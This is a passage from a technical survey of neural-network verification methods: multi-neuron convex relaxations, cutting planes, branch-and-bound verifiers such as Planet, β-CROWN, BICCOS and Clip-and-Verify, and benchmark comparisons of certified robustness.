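The upper side of the triangle spreads the total u over the inputs in proportion to dᵢ. At a given point, the tightest limit puts as much of u as possible on the inputs with the smallest tᵢ. So the only inequalities needed are those in which every cᵢ, with at most one exception, is 0 or dᵢ. Together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the input ranges, they describe the hull exactly.

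The number of these inequalities can reach 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 3 × 10¹⁵¹ for 500, but the verifier never has to list them all. Given a solution from the LP solver, it sorts the inputs by tᵢ and assigns coefficients in that order until it has used up u. If the solver's h exceeds the resulting limit, the inequality that sets this limit is the most violated one, and the verifier adds it to the program. Otherwise, the solution satisfies every inequality. A refinement avoids the full sort and takes time proportional to n.

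For neuron 1, d1 = d2 = 2 and u = 2, so the two limits are h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1. For neuron 2, they are h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. At the input (0.5, −0.5), z1 is 0 and the triangle allows h1 to be as large as 1, but the second limit on h1 reduces this maximum to 0.5.

With these limits, the lowest y the program allows at a given input is the larger of |x1| and |x2|. The triangles alone allow 0 at every input. The new value is 1 on the edges of the square, which is correct, but it is still 0 at the origin, so the LP minimum does not improve. The joint inequality raises that minimum to 1.

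The joint inequality is stronger here because it also implies the limits on each neuron. For example, h2 is at least 0 and at least x1 − x2, so h1 ≤ x1 + 1 − h2 implies both h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1. But a joint inequality of this kind needs at least two unstable neurons. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example with only one, the network x2 + max(0, x1 − x2) from the previous section. With both inputs in [0, 1], grouping unstable ReLUs leaves the upper bound at 1.5. Relaxing the neuron over its inputs x1 and x2 gives h ≤ 1 − x2, which yields the exact bound of 1.

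A verifier should keep the triangle when it adds these inequalities. The inequalities depend only on each input's own range, but the verifier may have tighter bounds on z from other methods. De Palma and colleagues show that dropping those bounds can make the relaxation looser than the triangle.

### Joint hulls for groups of ReLUs

Singh and colleagues call their general method k-ReLU, where k is the number of neurons in a group. For each layer it works as follows:

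1. Group the unstable neurons k at a time, putting those with the largest triangles together.
2. For each group, bound every sum of the z's with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, leaving out the case where all are 0. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities.
3. Split the resulting set by which neurons are on and which are off. Each of the up to 2ᵏ pieces is linear.
4. Compute the convex hull of the pieces, with one z and one h per neuron, and add its inequalities to the linear program.

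For neurons 1 and 2, step 2 produces eight inequalities, four describing the square and four describing the diamond. Step 4 then produces h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, which makes the upper sides of both triangles redundant.

The work increases quickly with k:

| Neurons per group | Inequalities on the z's | On/off patterns | Possible groups among 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 161,700 |
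| 5 | 242 | 32 | 75,287,520 |

Computing the hull is the hardest step because the computation required can grow exponentially with k. Singh and colleagues computed it exactly only for groups of two or three neurons. For groups of five, they combined the hulls of all ten subsets of three.

They tested this on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The volume of the box enclosing its ten outputs fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. Volume exaggerates the improvement because it multiplies ten side lengths. On average, each side became about five times shorter with pairs and eight times shorter with triples.

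On the first 100 test regions for a small convolutional MNIST network, the verifier kPoly certified 20 with the triangle relaxation and 35 with joint constraints on groups of neurons. With random groups it certified 34, so the choice of groups made little difference in this small test.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made it practical to use more groups. Its groups typically contain three to five neurons and may overlap, so one neuron can appear in several joint constraints. To limit the number of groups, PRIMA first divides a layer into sets, then selects groups within each set so that any two share no more than a chosen number of neurons.

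PRIMA also replaces the exact hull with a slightly larger one that takes polynomial time to compute. An exact algorithm converts between a list of a shape's corners and a list of its inequalities, which can take exponential time. PRIMA's partial conversion gives a result that is sound but may be looser than the exact hull. The method also splits the problem at z = 0 for one neuron after another, which breaks the hull computation into lower-dimensional ones. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA handles up to 100 times as many groups as earlier methods and verifies up to 14% more images on ReLU networks.

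### Images certified and time spent

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* compares the triangle LP with two verifiers that use the inequalities over a neuron's inputs. One of them, OptC2V, solves the triangle LP, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solving again. It does this for the hidden bounds as well as the final margin, so the triangles in later layers also shrink.

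FastC2V uses linear bound propagation instead of an LP solver. A backward pass gives a first bound and the network input that attains it. A forward pass then computes values for the hidden neurons from that input. If a neuron's value violates an inequality over that neuron's inputs, the inequality becomes its new upper line. A second backward pass uses the updated lines.

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed, an upper limit on the number any verifier could certify. All the networks except the last classify MNIST digits.

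| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (50.5) | 429 (137) | 441 | 842 |
| 9 × 100 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19.3) | 223 (386) | 384 (759) | 369 | 820 |
| 6 × 200 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25.2) | 344 (218) | 601 (403) | 574 | 901 |
| 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57.2) | 307 (2,825) | 528 (3,451) | 506 | 911 |
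| Small convolutional | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23.1) | 436 (55.4) | 347 | 746 |
| Large convolutional | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16.3) | 743 (24.9) | 771 (102) | 736 | 831 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15.3) | 373 (38.1) | 398 (105) | 399 | 482 |

OptC2V certified more images than the triangle LP on every network. It closed at least 23% to 46% of the gap between the triangle LP and the number of robust images. The absolute gains were smallest on the only two networks trained for robustness. OptC2V took 1.2 to 2.8 times as long as the triangle LP on six networks and about four times as long on the large convolutional one.

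FastC2V certified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks and was faster on all of them. On the 9 × 200 network, it took less than a minute per image, compared with 47 minutes for the LP. A verifier that uses a single well-chosen upper line can therefore certify more images than one that solves the triangle LP exactly.

Neither OptC2V nor kPoly is better in every case. Singh and colleagues report average times of 40 to 477 seconds for kPoly on these networks, but they used different machines. kPoly's results on the four dense MNIST networks also partly reflect the use of mixed-integer programming in the second layer, so they do not measure the effect of joint constraints alone.

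### Adding cuts to fast dual solvers

In the dual problem, each new inequality adds a multiplier. The full set of inequalities over a neuron's inputs would add far too many multipliers, but a verifier can leave most of them at zero and still have a valid lower bound. De Palma and colleagues use this in a solver called Active Set. It starts with the dual of the triangle relaxation and improves the multipliers by supergradient ascent. After a fixed number of steps, it finds the most violated inequality for each neuron, adds the corresponding multipliers and continues.

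Active Set reached better average bounds than Gurobi on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, in about a twentieth of the time. Gurobi added one cut per neuron to its linear program and ran on four CPU threads, while Active Set ran on a graphics processor. Active Set also gave better bounds in less time when it ran on four CPU threads.

The tighter bounds also helped a complete verifier with a one-hour limit per property. On three CIFAR-10 networks, replacing a dual solver for the triangle relaxation with Active Set reduced the share of properties that timed out from 19% to 7%, from 12% to 3% and from 4% to 2%. On the first network, the average number of subproblems fell from about 68,600 to 9,500.

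Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended linear bound propagation to arbitrary linear cuts. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and tunes it together with the slopes of the lower lines. On the running network, multiplying the joint inequality by β and adding it to y gives

y ≥ y + β(h1 + h2 − x1 − 1) = (1 − β)x1 + 2 − β − (1 − β)(h1 + h2).

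If β is at most 1, the coefficients of h1 and h2 are zero or negative, so the backward pass replaces h1 and h2 with the upper sides of their triangles, which add up to x1 + 2. All terms except β then cancel, leaving y ≥ β. Raising β from 0 to 1 lifts the bound from 0, which is the triangle relaxation's bound, to the true minimum of 1. When β exceeds 1, the coefficients become positive and the best available bound is 2 − β, which falls as β grows.

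A cut in GCP-CROWN can combine neurons from any layers and include the relaxed on/off variables of the mixed-integer program. For instance, if one neuron can be on only when another is on, a cut can require that its on/off variable not exceed the other's. Many of the strongest cuts in general mixed-integer solvers use such variables, which the triangle form eliminates.

Zhang and colleagues take their cuts from one of these solvers, which runs on the CPU with its own branching switched off while bound propagation and branching run on a graphics processor. The mixed-integer solver can often find useful cuts quickly, even for networks too large for it to verify. The combined verifier was the first to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, taking under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition. Both results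 include branching, so they do not show how much the cuts alone tighten the triangle LP.

### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

Because joint constraints take a lot of computation, a verifier can reserve them for the neurons where they seem most useful. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds this option to the Marabou verifier. The method adapts a score that branch and bound uses to choose which neuron to split, and selects two or three unstable neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

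For each form of lower or upper line, the method builds 4 joint inequalities for two neurons or 20 for three, all with fixed coefficients. It tightens the constant in each inequality by dual optimisation. It also computes the constant separately for every on/off combination of the selected neurons and keeps the loosest, which is valid for all combinations. Finally, it solves linear programs with the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network. Marabou runs up to ten rounds of this procedure before its search and uses DeepPoly, which requires less computation, during the search.

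In tests on 344 robustness queries, Marabou settled 202 with DeepPoly alone, 301 with joint constraints on selected neurons, and 94 with joint constraints on nearly all unstable neurons. The last version usually ran out of time, even with a limit of almost four hours per query. On one network, however, it settled all 36 queries, while the selective version settled 29 and DeepPoly settled 10.

Much of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of settled queries rose from 33 to 98. Most of the networks used LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, and none used only plain ReLUs. The baseline did not run the linear programs that the new method runs at the end, so those programs may account for part of the gain. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with k-ReLU and PRIMA to future work.

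### What remains out of reach, even with unlimited computation

Suppose a verifier could compute the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs, with all the neurons of the layer together. Mao and colleagues prove that its bounds would still be wrong for some ReLU networks. In their example, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and the first layer computes

g1 = max(0, p1) and g2 = max(0, p2), where p1 = −x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5 and p2 = −x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5.

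Further ReLUs then compute the output |g1 − 1| + |g2 − 1|. If g1 and g2 are both positive, their sum is −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either is zero, its term alone is 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give (g1, g2) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. The relaxation of the later layers can't exclude the midpoint, because it must cover every point in the first layer's relaxation. The lower bound is therefore at most 0.

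Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem either. If each hull covers any fixed fraction of the layers below one, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their values on unchanged until no single hull covers both parts of the network that matter. A single hull of all the layers always gives exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

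The same function can become easy to bound if a different network computes it. In the example,

|max(0, p) − 1| = 1 − max(0, p) + 2·max(0, p − 1),

so the output can be written as

2 − max(0, p1) + 2·max(0, p1 − 1) − max(0, p2) + 2·max(0, p2 − 1).

This network has one hidden layer of four ReLUs, and its output is linear in their values. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so minimizing over the joint hull of the four neurons gives exactly 1. With separate triangles, the bound on the rewritten network would be no higher than −0.8.

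Some functions need more than one hidden layer. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which the layer-by-layer hulls give exact bounds, for any given convex input region with flat faces. They add neurons to the hidden layers to carry the input forward. The hulls may be intractable to compute, so the theorem does not directly provide a practical verifier. Baader and colleagues showed that rewriting the network cannot always make the triangle relaxation exact, using the maximum of two inputs as a counterexample.

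## How do verifiers use linear programs when one bound is not enough?

On the running network, the triangle program gives y ≥ 0, which is too weak to prove the true property y > 0.5. A cut linking neurons 1 and 2 closes this gap, but useful cuts are harder to find in a large network. Branch and bound can instead work with an imperfect relaxation by splitting the problem into cases, computing a bound for each, and splitting again any case whose bound is still too low.

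### Splitting an unstable neuron

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the verifier can avoid the triangle by splitting the problem at z = 0. In one case it adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and replaces the triangle with h = z. In the other it adds z ≤ 0 and sets h = 0. Every input belongs to at least one case, so a property that holds in both cases holds for every input.

Suppose the verifier splits neuron 1 of the running network. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, and the upper side of neuron 2's triangle gives

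y = 2 − x2 − h2 ≥ 1 − (x1 + x2)/2.

The minimum is 0, at (1, 1). If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y ≥ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, which also has a minimum of 0, at (−1, −1), so the split does not improve the bound. At both points z2 = 0, where neuron 2's triangle has its largest error. Recomputing the bounds on z2 would not help, because z2 still ranges from −2 to 2 in each half of the square.

Splitting neuron 2 as well produces four programs without any triangles:

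| Case | Output | LP minimum | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2 − x1 | 1 | x1 = 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2 − x2 | 1 | x2 = 1 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2 + x2 | 1 | x2 = −1 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2 + x1 | 1 | x1 = −1 |

This proves y > 0.5 after seven linear programs: one for the whole square, two after the first split and four after the second.

Once a case fixes every neuron, its linear program describes the network exactly. If the program has no solution, the case contains no inputs. If its minimum is above the threshold, the property holds in that case. Otherwise the minimiser is a real counterexample. The search is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, but k unstable neurons can lead to 2ᵏ final cases, or about a million for k = 20. In practice the search depends on settling cases early. If fixing five of the 20 neurons is enough to prove the property in one case, the verifier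 can skip all 32,768 patterns of the other 15.

A verifier can also split the input region. Halving both input ranges of the running network gives four smaller squares, each with an LP minimum of 0.5, which is just too low to prove y > 0.5. Halving the ranges again proves it. But a square of side δ at the corner (1, 1) has a bound of 1 − δ/2, so this method approaches the true minimum of 1 without reaching it, while ReLU splitting reaches it after two levels. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes input splitting as inefficient for networks with many inputs and ReLU splitting as far more efficient. Input splitting remains common for control systems, which often have only a few inputs.

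### Planet: a SAT solver guided by linear programs

A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a list of logical clauses. Ehlers built Planet around one. Its Boolean variables record whether each ReLU is on or off and which input each max-pooling node selects. After computing the initial bounds, Planet repeats the following steps:

1. The SAT solver fixes any states that follow from the clauses it already has.
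2. Planet pushes the bounds of the fixed neurons through the network to see whether they determine the states of others. This takes far less time than a linear program.
3. When no more states follow, an LP solver checks whether any point satisfies the fixed states, the triangles of the remaining neurons and the condition for a counterexample.
4. If no point does, Planet adds a clause that forbids this combination of states, and the SAT solver backtracks.
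5. If a point exists and every state is fixed, Planet has found a counterexample. If some states are still open, the SAT solver chooses one and the search continues.

A clause that names every fixed neuron would exclude very little, so Planet tries to shorten it. It gives each state condition a slack, the amount by which a solution may violate it, and minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. It then fixes the largest slack at zero, so that condition must hold exactly, and solves again. It repeats this until the program becomes infeasible, at which point the conditions enforced so far are enough to explain the conflict.

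To verify y > 0.5 on the running network, Planet would look for a point with y ≤ 0.5. The linear program stays feasible when neuron 1 is fixed as on, but becomes infeasible when neuron 2 is fixed as on too. This gives the clause "neurons 1 and 2 are not both on". If the network had ten more unstable neurons, the clause would exclude all 1,024 of their on/off patterns when neurons 1 and 2 are both on.

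Planet also gets information from feasible programs by minimising the total output of the undecided ReLUs. If the minimum is positive, at least one of them must be on, and Planet can add this as a clause, provided that the max-pooling values in the solution are valid. The solution often gives many undecided neurons their correct values. Planet records that this combination of states passed the check, so it doesn't need to solve another linear program if the search reaches it later.

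Ehlers tested the method on a simplified digit classifier with an accuracy of 95.05%. The first three rows of the table are for tests of whether noise can make the network classify one image of a 3 as a 4. The other rows are for searches for any image where the network scores 2 above every other digit by a given margin.

| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to ±8% per pixel | no misclassification | 1 min 46.8 s |
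| Noise of up to ±12% per pixel | none | stopped after 4 hours |
| Noise that differs by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels | no misclassification | 9 min 2.4 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 35 | none | stopped after 4 hours |
| A 2 by a margin of 50 | no such image | 4 min 41 s |

In the noise tests, pixels near the edge of the image stayed fixed. In the last four rows, the search seems hardest near the boundary between true and false. A margin of 30 is possible and one of 50 is not. Both results took much less time than the margin of 35, which remained undecided. In the ±12% test, Planet learned long clauses, each of which excluded few patterns. It also had no special rule for choosing which neuron to split, a weakness that Ehlers acknowledged.

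### How a mixed-integer solver searches

A mixed-integer solver does almost the same search using the exact encoding, which has an on/off variable a for each unstable neuron. It first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle program. If the minimum is too low and some a is fractional, the solver creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 (the case z ≤ 0) and one with a = 1 (the case z ≥ 0). It solves a linear program for each subproblem and discards those whose minimum is high enough.

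At the corner (1, 1) of the running network, the first program has a1 = 1 and a2 = ½. Only neuron 2 has a fractional value, so the solver would split it first. As when splitting neuron 1 first, the bound stays at 0 until the solver has split both neurons.

General solvers also add cuts and reuse earlier solutions through the dual simplex method, and they have been optimised for decades. Their speed still depends heavily on the relaxation. Ehlers compared Planet with the commercial solver Gurobi on 500 problems from a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Gurobi was too slow to be practical with a plain encoding, but it was slightly faster than Planet on most problems once the triangle constraints and Planet's tightened bounds were added. Planet's search strategy was not necessarily worse, because Planet used a less optimised LP solver.

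Ferrari and colleagues report that verifiers based on a single mixed-integer program often fail to compute sound bounds for larger networks in a reasonable time.

### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

Most leading verifiers now keep the search tree but replace the LP at each node with linear bound propagation. The subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in which neurons they fix, so a GPU can bound many of them at once. Each bound may be looser than the LP's, so the search may need more subproblems, but each subproblem takes much less time.

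After a split, the backward pass replaces the triangle with h = z or h = 0, but it still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the split condition. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the case z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from the output. This never raises the output, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the output. In the case z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. Either term changes only the coefficient of z during the pass, and the verifier can tune β by gradient ascent along with the slopes α.

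The four lower bounds in the earlier table do not need β, because the minimum over the whole square is already 1 in each case. An upper bound does need it. When neurons 1 and 2 are both on, y = 2 − x1, and the two conditions together imply x1 ≥ 0, so y is at most 2. Without β, the pass also considers x1 = −1 and returns 3. With multipliers,

y ≤ 2 − x1 + β1(x1 + x2) + β2(x1 − x2),

and the maximum of the right-hand side over the square is 2 + |β1 + β2 − 1| + |β1 − β2|. Setting both multipliers to 0.25 lowers the bound to 2.5, and setting both to 0.5 gives the correct value of 2.

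The order of the splits also affects the size of the tree. Verifiers usually estimate how much each split would improve the bound and choose the neuron with the highest score. Ferrari and colleagues add a correction for computation time, since some splits can create more work than others.

They also point out that the approach works less well on large networks, because when many neurons are unstable, fixing one of them changes the bound very little. Their verifier, MN-BaB, therefore adds joint constraints on several neurons to every subproblem and enforces them with further multipliers. Each subproblem takes longer to solve, but there are far fewer of them. They report up to 28% higher certified accuracy than earlier verifiers on challenging networks.

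### Turning finished cases into cuts

In ordinary branch and bound, proving one case does nothing for the others. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, reuse these proofs in a method called BICCOS. If the property holds whenever neurons 1 and 2 are both on, a counterexample cannot have both on, so the verifier can add

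a1 + a2 ≤ 1

to every open subproblem. This is Planet's conflict clause written as a linear inequality. It can exclude real runs of the network, but only runs that the verifier has already proved safe. In general, the on/off variables of the neurons fixed as on, minus those of the neurons fixed as off, must add up to at most the number fixed as on minus one.

Such a cut is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other branch already differs from the finished case in at least one neuron and so satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore drops the neurons that contributed least to the proof and checks whether the property still follows from the rest. If it does, the shorter cut rules out more patterns and can affect other branches. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another.

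These cuts scale better than cuts from a mixed-integer solver. GCP-CROWN relies on such a solver, which may find no cuts before the time limit on a large network. Zhou and colleagues found that solver cuts brought no improvement on image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. On these networks, BICCOS improved modestly on β-CROWN, proving 125 properties compared with 119 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 140 compared with 135 on TinyImageNet. A later run for the Clip-and-Verify paper found smaller gains, with BICCOS proving 121 and 138 properties and β-CROWN again proving 119 and 135.

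### Updating hidden bounds without an LP solver

A split also narrows the possible values of other neurons, but a verifier misses this if it keeps its initial hidden bounds. Zhou and colleagues designed Clip-and-Verify to recover some of this information quickly. Bound propagation has already produced linear upper and lower bounds on each neuron as functions of the network's input. If a case requires z ≥ 0, the upper bound on z must also be at least zero. The verifier can use this linear condition on the input to tighten other bounds.

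The method applies these conditions in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input satisfying a condition, then re-evaluates the stored lines over the smaller box. On one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass. Complete clipping keeps the slanted condition and minimises a neuron's line subject to it. With a single condition, the dual problem has one multiplier, and the verifier can find its exact best value by sorting the points where the slope of the dual changes. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

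One pass of this kind can miss the exact answer. In the upper bound on y above, suppose β2 starts at 0. Every β1 between 0 and 1 then gives a bound of 3, and the algorithm sets β1 to 0 or 1. Adjusting β2 afterwards doesn't help, because the bound falls to 2 only when both multipliers are ½. An exact LP over x1 and x2 returns 2 directly.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the loss was small on average. A round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten simplex iterations, and their average errors were similar. The table shows how many properties each verifier proved with a ReLU-splitting search.

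| Verifier | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit for any verifier | 168 | 157 |

Clipping gave larger gains here than the cuts from BICCOS, and the two worked well together.

For networks with few inputs, where the search splits the input region, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% on one benchmark, from 142 million to 5.3 million. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping needed fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,166. On a difficult stability proof for a drone controller, however, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking about 29 hours and 1.5 billion subproblems.

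### Small linear programs over the input

A linear program stays small if its only variables are the network's inputs. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use such programs to split the input region along slanted boundaries. Their example is a network that computes max(x1, x2) for inputs between 0 and 1. Repeatedly halving one input's range at a time never proves that the output is at most 1, because some of the resulting boxes always cross the line x1 = x2, where the ReLU switches. Splitting along that line proves the bound immediately.

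In deeper layers, the boundary where a neuron switches is not a straight line in the input space, so the verifier DCut uses the neuron's lower and upper lines instead. This can produce three subproblems: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one where its state is still uncertain. Because of the third, the search may not terminate. For each subproblem, DCut rotates the coordinates so that the slanted boundary becomes one side of a box, then solves small linear programs to compute the box's limits.

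Hjort and Rezine tested DCut on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. It needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an older verifier that halves input ranges, in 93.53% of cases. In one case the number of proved subproblems fell from 33,000 to 64. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because solving the linear programs took more time than it saved. The tests didn't include a current GPU verifier, so they mainly show that better-placed splits can make the tree much smaller.

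Fit-LRP gives a stronger reason to use exact linear programs, because a box around its slanted regions can give a very loose bound. In a spacecraft docking problem, proving safety required a negative bound. The box gave a bound of +23.1, while the exact program gave −0.82, so no split was needed. On the hardest region of a robot-arm problem, replacing only the final step of Clip-and-Verify with exact programs cut the search from 36,372 subproblems to 1,890, and the time from over 100 seconds to 10.4.

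The comparison with a graphics processor needs more care because Yarbrough and colleagues changed two things at once, using exact programs and dividing the domain into regions in advance. For the robot arm and an epidemic model, these are the regions where a small ReLU network is linear, so the division fixes all of that network's neurons before the search starts. The table gives total times in seconds.

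| Problem | α,β-CROWN on a GPU, undivided | α,β-CROWN on one CPU core, by region | Fit-LRP on one CPU core, by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 7.5 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Robot arm | 27,205 | 9,701 | 8,253 |
| Epidemic | 25,665 | 6,078 | 4,178 |

For the epidemic model, the division alone made the proof 4.2 times faster, and Fit-LRP made it about 1.5 times faster again. Yarbrough and colleagues credit the division with much of the advantage. These problems have at most eight input variables, so the result is weak evidence about image classifiers with thousands of pixels.

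### What the leading tools use

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition, as it had in 2024 and 2025. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with ReLU splitting, tuned hidden bounds and cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. For smaller networks, it can instead compute tight hidden bounds with α-CROWN and then pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Some benchmarks therefore require a Gurobi licence. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, also requires one, but the second- and third-placed tools do not.

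A verifier that relies on bound propagation can also use an LP solver on a case where every neuron is fixed but the multipliers are not yet optimal. The LP is exact in such a case, so solving it either proves the case or gives a counterexample.

Teams could choose between equally priced machines with or without a graphics processor (GPU). The top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU, and the three tools that used only CPUs came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. The ranking adds up scores over all benchmarks, and some tools did not enter every one, so it does not isolate the effect of the hardware.

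The competition's networks range from collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs to CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with tens of millions of parameters. Size alone does not determine how much a verifier can prove. With clipping and BICCOS, α,β-CROWN proved 72% of the TinyImageNet properties, where the upper limit was 78.5%. On a much smaller CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, the best result Zhou and colleagues report for BICCOS is 54.5%, where the upper limit was 65%.
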